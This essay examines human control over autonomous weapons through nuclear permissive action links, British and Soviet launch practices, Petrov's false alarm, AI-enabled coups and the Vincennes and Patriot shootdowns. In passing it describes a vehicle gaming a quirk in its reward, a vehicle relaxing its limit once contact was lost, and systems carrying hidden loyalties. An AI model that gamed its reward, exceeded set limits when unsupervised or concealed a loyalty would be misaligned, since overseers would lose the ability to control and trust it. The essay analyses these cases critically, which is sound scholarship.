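Engineers can train a machine with something like an incentive, a numerical reward for the behaviour they want. But the machine learns to do whatever raises the reward, which may not be what they intended. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a driverless supply vehicle that has learned to prefer a familiar beacon because of a quirk in its reward. As a result, it keeps following the platoon sergeant around, and the soldiers conclude that it has grown fond of him.

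Wiener warned that the makers of a machine for nuclear war would have to train it on war games, because they could not train it on real examples. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules but sacrifice the country's survival.

Wiener also compared the problem to slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent enough to help them and completely subservient, which he thought was impossible. Armies have partly escaped this contradiction because they don't ask for complete subservience. They want soldiers who think, and they constrain that thinking through law, shared values and the threat of punishment. An army that wants a machine to think for itself needs substitutes for all three.

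Some controls on a machine can come from its design, such as limits on area and time, logs that investigators can read afterwards, and a program that stops when it loses its position. Others can come from people. Programmers, manufacturers, testers and the officer who switches the weapon on are agents with careers and contracts to lose, and an army can monitor, reward and punish them in the usual way. It can make a manufacturer worry about hiding a bad test result, even though the threat of a court martial has no effect on the launcher itself.

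### Control or command?

Most of the argument about how people should direct autonomous weapons has used the phrase "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep substantive control over a weapon's use of force. It has no agreed definition. Drawing on two earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues list four common elements:

- Operators have enough training and clear enough information to make good decisions.
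- They can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
- Designers and testers have made sure that the weapon is predictable and reliable.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from the first design until the weapon leaves service.

The second element states the veto test in words. A fast weapon may fail this test, and a weapon beyond radio range certainly will. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict it until a person can supervise everything it does. They add that a permanent link gives the enemy something to jam.

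They propose meaningful human command instead. People would set the intent, limits and authority without needing to steer what the machine does within them. The two ideas are closer than their names suggest, because Hepworth and colleagues accept that meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to operate the machine by hand. Both sides want trained people, tested machines and clear accountability. They differ mainly over weapons that nobody can interrupt. Strict supporters of control would refuse to use such a weapon, while supporters of command would allow it if someone had set suitable limits beforehand.

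### Deciding in advance

Kate Devitt (2023), an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, brought the phrase "meaningful human command" into this debate in a chapter of the same name. She starts from three situations in which a person can't supervise a machine in real time. The machine may be one of many working at once, as in a swarm. It may act too fast, like a program that responds to a cyberattack. Or it may act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention, like an underwater vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean.

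Devitt models her "advance control directive" on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment a patient wants if they later become unable to decide. The control directive would record what an autonomous system may do in situations where its commander will be unable to decide in time.

The directive would come at the end of a long planning process. Commanders and specialists would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. They would run a cyber defence slowly enough to examine each decision, and speed up an ocean crossing so that they didn't miss the few important moments among weeks without incident. People with the authority would then choose which actions to allow. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive permitted.

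A directive avoids the veto test because the commander decides in advance, with six weeks rather than six seconds to think about a type of target. It also meets Wiener's demand for information better than a blurred dot would, since she has seen how the system behaves in hundreds of simulated cases. But she is deciding about types of situation she expects, which may not include friendly aircraft changing their route on Thursday.

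The medical comparison is weaker here. A doctor reads the patient's directive and can see when it doesn't fit, perhaps because a new treatment has appeared since the patient signed it. An autonomous weapon carries out its directive with no person there to make that check. The patient is also deciding about her own body, while the commander is authorising harm to other people, who have not consented. The directive can still be useful, but the medical precedent supports planning ahead more than it supports carrying out the plan without anyone present.

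Devitt treats the directive as a kind of contract that spells out how far people may trust the system. She mentions an obligation on both the AI and its developer. Pigeau and McCann would object to placing one on the AI, since responsibility needs someone to accept it and a machine can't. The contract makes more sense between the commander, the developer and the armed force. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not explain behaviour that nobody predicted, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the law and ethics. Her chapter proposes a method but not the legal rules that a real directive would need.

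### Can a machine follow mission command?

Hepworth and colleagues go further and treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command. A U.S. Air Force major had already made a similar case. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommended the principles as a guide for commanders who use such weapons, and put trust at the centre. In the same year Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, rated how far a machine could meet the principles itself. Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings:

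| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, if a working model of the mission is enough |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set limits |

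The new ratings rest on recent advances in AI and on an invented story in which a soldier is badly wounded and the threat from enemy missiles rules out air evacuation. His commander sends him to hospital in a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes that differ in speed and visibility to the enemy, and the commander picks the middle one. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to contact her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey.

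On the way, the vehicle slows down because it is raising too much dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it doesn't need approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted the soldier saved, the vehicle hidden and delay avoided. She receives the news partway through and approves.

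The story clearly shows what command without steering could look like. It is weak evidence for the ratings because its writers decided that the vehicle would interpret the commander correctly, and they could as easily have had it misread her.

The choice of mission also makes the vehicle's initiative look safer than it might be in a weapon. On an hour's drive, the difference between the 5 per cent allowed and the 7 per cent used is just over a minute, and few people would object to that to save a life. But the vehicle was following a rule that let it relax a limit when it lost contact. If a weapon followed that rule, an enemy could give it more freedom by jamming its link. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires roughly the opposite, since the weapon would have to break off or seek human input.

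Several of the ratings also depend on reading the principle narrowly. A machine can calculate risk, but in the story the commander accepts that risk and the wounded soldier bears it. Shared understanding gets a "yes", although Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured it only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and haven't defined it for the machine.

Trust is the only principle that a machine plainly fails in both columns. Hepworth and colleagues replace it with the commander's confidence that the machine will do what its tests suggest. This confidence can grow with use. In a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, cited by Michael, American troops who direct air strikes from the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them.

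However, mutual trust also means that a gunner will report his own mistake, or tell his commander that the order is wrong, because he expects her to listen. Designers can make a machine report its faults, but only the kinds they have built it to detect.

### Does the weapon reshape its commander?

All these theories assume that a commander forms an intention and then passes it on to people or machines. Some scholars object that the system also shapes the intention.

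Suchman and Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, argue against the growing automation of weapons and against treating it as an inevitable advance. According to the summary of their argument in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, agency, the capacity to act and make choices, is an effect of how people and machines are joined together rather than something either has by itself. A pilot, a targeting screen, a database and a missile can together do what none of them could do alone, and if someone changes the screen, the pilot's choices change too.

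In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz applies a similar idea to the person in or on the loop. She rejects the assumption that weapons are neutral tools. One of her examples is ATLAS, an American programme to help the crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. The system was to show the operator a list of "objects of interest" and leave the choice to him, but he would not have drawn up the list or set the pace.

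Schwarz describes several limits on what such an operator can do. Automation bias affects him most under time pressure. He may not know how the system reached its answer, and frequent software updates can make this worse because the system may no longer behave as he has learned to expect. The machine may also act before anyone can think, as Wiener feared.

She illustrates the second limit with a program that distinguished wolves from dogs by checking for snow in the background. The researchers had chosen their photographs to produce this fault, so the example shows that the fault can happen, but not how often. Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries made a similar point about a real weapon in 2014, when he told a trade fair that his company's attack drone could surprise an operator who wasn't clear about its logic.

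Schwarz concludes from these limits that a person can't exercise full moral agency through such a system. In her view, moral responsibility requires adequate knowledge, some ability to foresee the result, and a decision that is the person's own. She also fears that soldiers who leave hard choices to machines will become worse at making them. This threatens meaningful human command as much as meaningful human control. If a system proposes the routes, calculates their risks and recommends one, it may do much to shape the commander's intent, which it is supposed to carry out. In the story of the wounded soldier, the commander chose from three routes that the vehicle had offered her.

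The best reply is that a commander can be influenced without losing control. Human staff also draw up lists, set the pace and leave things out, and a general who chooses among her staff's three plans still commands. Hepworth and colleagues add that a weapon's use always follows a chain of human decisions, including those to buy, test and deploy it. Suchman and Weber don't deny this. They hold that people and machines act inseparably in modern war, and that law and politics must define what the humans are responsible for.

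Some recent research also supports the reply. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews a book by Anthony King, who interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors. According to the review, the interviews led King to reject both the idea that AI is replacing humans and the idea that it is becoming their equal teammate. His interviewees know the systems well, though many also have reasons to reassure the public.

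The reply does more to establish who should answer for an attack than to show that anyone really decided on it. A general can question her staff, ask what they left out and send them back to try again. If the operator of a targeting system can't do any of this in the time he has, there is still a chain of human decisions, but most of the deciding happened before his turn. Schwarz herself thinks meaningful human control is worth keeping as a legal idea because it guarantees at least some human involvement. Her argument gives armies a reason to look for responsibility higher up, among the people who chose the system, set its pace and decided how much its operator could see.

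## Nuclear locks and soldiers who refused: historical cases

For more than sixty years, nuclear forces have used devices for some of the control that armies otherwise get from soldiers' obedience. Their experience is the best historical guide to how far a device can replace that obedience. A lock can stop an officer from firing without an order, but it can't make him carry out an order to fire.

### Always and never

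Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when a lawful authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Peter Feaver, whose principal-agent theory came later, called this the always/never problem. The two aims conflict. According to War on the Rocks, leaders want to rule out accidents and unauthorised use, but they also want an enemy to be certain of retaliation, even after a surprise attack. If the air force keeps a bomb in a vault three hours' drive from its aircraft, a rogue pilot can't drop it, but the air force can't use it in time if enemy missiles arrive in thirty minutes.

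Nuclear specialists call the measures that keep weapons usable "positive control" and those that prevent unwanted use "negative control". Narang (2020) describes how states balance the two, and how they choose between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders use codes, locks or separate storage to keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves for as long as they can. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders hold weapons they can fire. A state may move from one to the other as a crisis gets worse.

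Delegation lets commanders respond even if an attack kills their leaders. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in such an emergency. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* says leaders would much rather avoid this, because they approve an attack before they know its time or circumstances. Anyone who switches on an autonomous weapon for a week accepts a similar uncertainty. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis also make unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

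A common compromise is to require several people to agree. Suppose that a launch needs *n* officers, that each would refuse a valid order with probability *r*, and that each would accept a false one with probability *w*. If they judge independently, the chances that each kind of order goes through are:

valid order: (1 − *r*)ⁿ

false order: *w*ⁿ

If *r* is 2 per cent and *w* is 10 per cent, a valid order given to one officer succeeds 98 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent. With three officers, a valid order still succeeds about 94 per cent of the time, but a false one succeeds only once in a thousand. Adding officers therefore strengthens "never" a lot and weakens "always" slightly. But this gain depends on the officers judging independently. If all three read the same faulty screen, the third adds little protection.

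### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code. The United States adopted these locks because of its weapons in Europe, many of which it had assigned to allied aircraft and missiles. American custodians were supposed to keep control of the weapons until war came. In 1960, Americans touring European bases saw a single American soldier with a rifle guarding allied aircraft that carried American bombs.

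President John F. Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American as well as allied. His order, The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which set out four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

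- to stop one mentally ill person from setting off a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirement of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions already partly achieved the first aim and that adding the lock would probably achieve it fully. He was also sure that the lock would deter troops from using weapons without authority. It could not yet stop a thief who had time to work around it, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. His review did not cover the legal question.

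The recommended lock was electromechanical and opened only with a preset number. For some bombs, engineers would fit a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed in order to work. Crews of short-range missiles would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett nuclear weapon was so small that it presented what Wiesner called a particularly difficult problem, and he had no lock to offer for it.

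Any level of command could hold the code, so the same lock could serve different policies. If a distant headquarters held the code, control was assertive. If the American custodian at the base held it, the weapon was as ready as before, and its security again depended on him.

The United States added locks to its nuclear weapons in stages. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials postponed a decision about locks for Minuteman long-range missiles until they had a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that after the locks were installed, the air force set every code to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, control of the missiles depended in practice on institutions, despite the locks.

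### Britain's letters and keys

In 1962 Britain's Minister of Defence responded to a similar worry by writing to NATO's supreme commanders in Europe and the Atlantic. He asked them not to order British officers to use nuclear weapons until they had made sure that the British government agreed. *The bomber will always get through* (2024) explains that he wanted to spare British officers from having to question an order. He trusted the two commanders to check for the government's agreement instead of relying on a lock.

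Britain relied on the same trust to control its own bombs. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) reports that until 1998, a person could arm one by opening a panel with a coin and turning a bicycle-lock key. This required no code or second person, although procedures called for guards and witnesses around the bomb. The government's chief scientific adviser had recommended coded locks in the 1960s, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be wrong to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders.

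The navy now carries all of Britain's nuclear weapons, on submarines armed with Trident missiles. In 1995 a minister declined to tell the House of Lords whether the weapons had coded locks (Hansard, 1995). UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* now states that they have none. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), by a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains why. Each new Prime Minister writes a letter to every submarine captain, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. If the missiles needed a code held in London, the same attack would leave the submarine unable to fire them.

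Only the Prime Minister, or a deputy the Prime Minister has named, can order a launch. In March 2025 the captain of HMS *Vanguard* showed Keir Starmer where the submarine's launch key is kept, according to The Japan Times (2025). Two people handle the Prime Minister's message at every stage. On board, two officers other than the captain check that it is genuine and decode it. The captain must also complete a long procedure before he opens the Prime Minister's letter of last resort. These institutional controls make it hard for one person to act alone, but a crew that conspired would already have everything it needed to fire.

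The Americans assume that almost any officer might break down or give in to pressure, so they use a lock to keep officers from firing on their own, while the British trust a trained crew not to fire without an order. Both rely on officers to obey a valid order. The US Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

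Robert Forsyth's account suggests that the British assumption about valid orders was not always safe. Forsyth was second in command of a submarine armed with Polaris, Trident's predecessor. In a comment beneath Gower's article, he recalls that he and his captain agreed not to fire unless they had clear signs that Britain was under attack. If the BBC was still broadcasting *The Archers*, a long-running radio serial, they would wait and might even break radio silence to call home. Gower replied that this was insubordination and had left "a gaping hole" in the security of Britain and NATO. Forsyth considers it responsible preparation for a terrible decision. If his recollection, decades after the event, is accurate, two officers had set their own conditions for using the deterrent without the government's knowledge, and a coded lock would not have revealed or changed their agreement.

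The safety record doesn't show which approach is better, because neither country is known to have had an unauthorised nuclear launch. Britain has kept a submarine on patrol continuously since 1969, which makes 57 years without a known unauthorised launch. Under the statistical rule of thumb for trials without a failure, that record supports only about 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below roughly 5 per cent, and a risk close to that limit would be very high for an event of this kind.

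### Perimeter and its crew

Soviet planners worried that an American strike would kill the people who could order retaliation. One of their responses was Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", a system for sending launch orders after such a strike. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Soviet strategic weapons were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. To enable them to launch, the national leadership had to send a "preliminary command", which also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch. The post could do so only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Perimeter's command missiles could then send the order straight to the silos.

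Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes a system with three duty officers deep underground and sensors to detect the light, pressure and ground tremors of nuclear explosions. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom those officers had. Soviet documents record a 1980s proposal for a fully automatic mode, which leaders could activate in a dangerous period after warning the enemy. Podvig finds that the proposal lacked support and that the system never operated this way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide.

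Perimeter made a bigger difference lower in the chain of command. An order that travels through armies, divisions and silo crews passes many people who might question it. Perimeter's missiles bypassed them all, so the decision would have rested with a few officers in bunkers, cut off from the outside world, with little to go on except their instruments. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, visited those bunkers in the early 1980s. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he came to doubt the systems he had devoted his career to, and thought it stupid to keep Perimeter secret because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

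### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual picture showed no missiles. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. An investigation later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

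Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that the program could not take into account. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. An engineer could have given the program a rule about small attacks, but Petrov was also judging how far to trust the program itself, which is harder to build into it.

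Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", though Petrov is usually said to have prevented a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and several command centres stood between Petrov and any decision to launch. Podvig finds no evidence that the officers there were about to treat the attack as real. At most they would have sent the preliminary command, after which Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgement mattered, but it was one of several safeguards, and the decision not to rely on warnings alone may have been more important.

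A less famous incident gives better evidence of how Soviet officers generally behaved. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. About thirty command centres received it, but only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. Their scepticism was useful that day, but it would have alarmed a leader who wanted the weapons always to work, since the same officers might have doubted a real order.

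### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States' 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy that artificial intelligence should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the President can order nuclear use.

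China's main commitment came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement didn't define human control or provide a way to check that either side complied. It is also narrower than the American policy, because it mentions only the decision. A president who decided within minutes, based on a machine-generated warning that no officer like Petrov had examined, would arguably comply with it. The American wording about "informing" the decision offers more protection, though it doesn't specify how carefully the human must check.

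Experts who discuss artificial intelligence in nuclear command want assurances about its worst-case performance, not just good average performance, because even a small error could be catastrophic (The Republic of Agora, 2025).

### When soldiers refuse

Refusal also limits what rulers can do to their own people. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), police and soldiers can refuse particular orders, and they can also overthrow a government that harms them or the communities they come from, or let others overthrow it.

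Research on coups and uprisings supports the idea that soldiers' refusals matter. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half failed. Plotters usually begin with only a small part of the army, so their success depends heavily on what the rest does. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan think one reason is that security forces are more likely to change sides when they face unarmed crowds. The effect is hard to measure, because soldiers may also desert a government that is already losing.

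Principle is only one of the motives of soldiers who refuse orders. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana and elsewhere, found that officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station so they can broadcast confidently, which can persuade other units that the coup has already succeeded.

Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in the capital. The authorities replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army went in without him. In Moscow in August 1991, by contrast, commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal often stops a determined government when it spreads through key units, but rarely when it comes from a single officer.

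Rulers have long tried to reduce their dependence on such people. They build rival forces that watch each other, promote relatives, and recruit from loyal minorities or from abroad. These methods have drawbacks of their own, and the ruler still depends on somebody.

### An army that can't refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that automated forces could end this dependence. In their account, anyone seizing power has until now needed many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians. If machines can do that work, a small group could seize power even if those people refused to help. Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes. A head of state could openly acquire systems that obey him personally. Someone who builds or maintains the systems could give them a secret loyalty, hidden until the coup. Or a few people could have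 sole access to an AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan the coup and attack their opponents' computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might take over an automated army through a cyber attack.

A coup needs much less automation than holding down a country for years, which might take machines for patrols, prisons, repairs and supply. If plotters control enough drones to take the capital and frighten off other units, Singh's findings suggest that many human soldiers would stand aside. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders could therefore become a weaker check well before armies replace most of their people with machines.

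An obvious safeguard is to require several authorisations, as nuclear forces do. In Soviet practice, the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff apparently held a call before anyone sent the preliminary command. A parliament and a supreme court could each hold part of a code that an automated force needs to operate inside the country, so that a president couldn't use it there alone. But the formula for several officers assumes independent judgement, and the code-holders may show little of it if the president appoints them all. A person who can rewrite the software may not need the codes. The safeguard also makes the force less certain to work when it is needed. If an invader kills one of the holders, the army may have to fight without its machines, so planners will want an emergency bypass, which plotters could also use.

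Designers could also build machines to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his co-authors favour systems that follow the law and won't help anyone stage a coup, along with audits to find secret loyalties. Such a machine could be more reliable than soldiers who wait to see who is winning. But both sides in a coup usually claim to be acting lawfully. When Spanish officers seized parliament in February 1981, some of them claimed to be acting for the king. King Juan Carlos had to telephone commanders and then appear on television in uniform to make clear that he opposed them. A machine would need some way to tell a real broadcast from a forgery and to identify who had authority. A simple ban on operating in the capital would be easier to build, but it would also stop the machines from defending the capital against a foreign army.

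The strongest objection to treating human discretion as a safeguard is its record. In Chile in 1973, the armed forces used their discretion to overthrow an elected president, Salvador Allende. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent six months earlier, but he could do little to stop the military from defecting. The army's commander, Carlos Prats, had respected the constitution but resigned under pressure from fellow officers less than three weeks before the coup. A force that reliably obeyed the elected government might have saved Chilean democracy.

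People who are free to refuse an order may still obey it. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his men to kill the Jews of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. More dropped out once the shooting began, but most took part, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people.

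These cases weaken the argument that human armies are safe, but they don't show that automated ones are. Chilean officers had to persuade one another, which took time and could have failed. Changing the software of an automated force might take only one person and no persuasion. But the plotter would also face a new risk. As a reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented, anyone who seizes power this way must trust the AI to hand it over, and would have few human forces left to control the AI. That risk might deter a cautious general, but coup plotters are seldom especially cautious.

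### From a lock to a weapon that chooses targets

Permissive action links are the clearest success of technical control in this history, but their job is very narrow. The lock compares one number with another, regardless of who the enemy is, whether the order is wise, or what lies beneath the bomb. If the number entered is wrong, the lock does nothing, which is nearly always the safest result. Engineers can also test it thoroughly because they know what a correct input looks like.

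A weapon that chooses targets has to interpret its surroundings through sensors, which the enemy will try to deceive. It also has no safe default. If an air-defence launcher holds its fire when its data are ambiguous, it may let a missile through, and if it fires, it may destroy an airliner. Its task is closer to that of the Soviet satellite warning software in 1983, which misread a signal from real sensors in unusual light. That software could only raise an alarm, and the people who received it had time to doubt it.

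The history of nuclear locks therefore supports using devices to control who can activate an autonomous weapon. The commander beside the river could have a launcher that stays inert until headquarters sends a code and needs a new code every six hours. This would keep a thief or a rogue gunner from using it, and would limit how long a forgotten launcher stayed dangerous. It would not make the launcher any better at selecting which aircraft to fire at during those six hours.

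## Accident investigations: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Air-defence crews have relied for decades on computers that track aircraft and help tell friendly ones from hostile ones. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often reconstruct what the computers recorded, what people believed and who decided to fire. Official records describe in detail how the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and how American Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

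### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m. on 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time. Seven minutes after the airliner left, two of the ship's missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out his findings and his superiors' comments.

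The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that identifying them still required human judgement.

When Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, an operator first labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy". According to a less heavily censored copy of the US Department of Defense report, local directives applied that label to every aircraft coming from Iran.

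The next mistake involved both a person and a machine. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The airliner replied in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield. The zone covered by his IFF signals did not move with the selected aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that the equipment could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, since the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far that day. Aegis, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode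 II reply from the airliner.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Rogers practised command by negation and left the air picture to an experienced officer beside him.

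The crew radioed warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies but got no answer. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the civilian frequency. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

When the airliner was 28 miles away, the crew of the *Vincennes* told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that they would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, provided that they warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the aircraft's identity. His approval therefore added a second person to the decision, but not the independent judgement that makes a rule requiring several officers to agree effective.

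Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because his ship had detected no radar signals from an F-14. At about 15 miles, the sailor who passed on information about aircraft began to report that the plane was descending, but the Aegis tapes show it was still climbing. The officer beside Rogers repeated the reports to him without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. The officer later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens Rogers used could not display live altitude.

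Rogers had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

### Did the misread data matter?

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the reports that the aircraft was descending. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The sailor was sure he was watching an F-14 attack. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The sailor might have confused altitude with range on his display, or others might have heard his falling range figures as altitudes.

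The stress explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed and could not test it. The crew's memories are little help. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was actually the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis for information. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy that came from a military airfield, headed straight for the ship and ignored warnings. If Crowe was right, better altitude data would not have saved the airliner, and the rule about aircraft from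 Iran mattered more. All three defended Rogers's decision given what he had been told.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner and correctly judged it harmless. The captain noted the aircraft's height, the absence of fighter radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two members of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. But the *Sides* was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

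Crist ordered a correction to the rule that treated all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies, and the task force revised its radio warnings. Fogarty recommended that the navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens, making the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft, and training crews against targets that behaved like airliners. The Secretary of Defense forwarded the recommendations for action. Crist had also given the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the Secretary had it withdrawn.

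### The Tornado and its missing reply

The Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it, so a person is on the loop. The operator depends on the computer's classification in both modes.

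At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

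An IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado sent none. Its IFF equipment had probably lost power, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before take-off and found it working. The battery could also have tried to identify the jet through an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

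The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why it lacked the codes, and it left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The crew launched the missile, as the rules for self-defence allowed.

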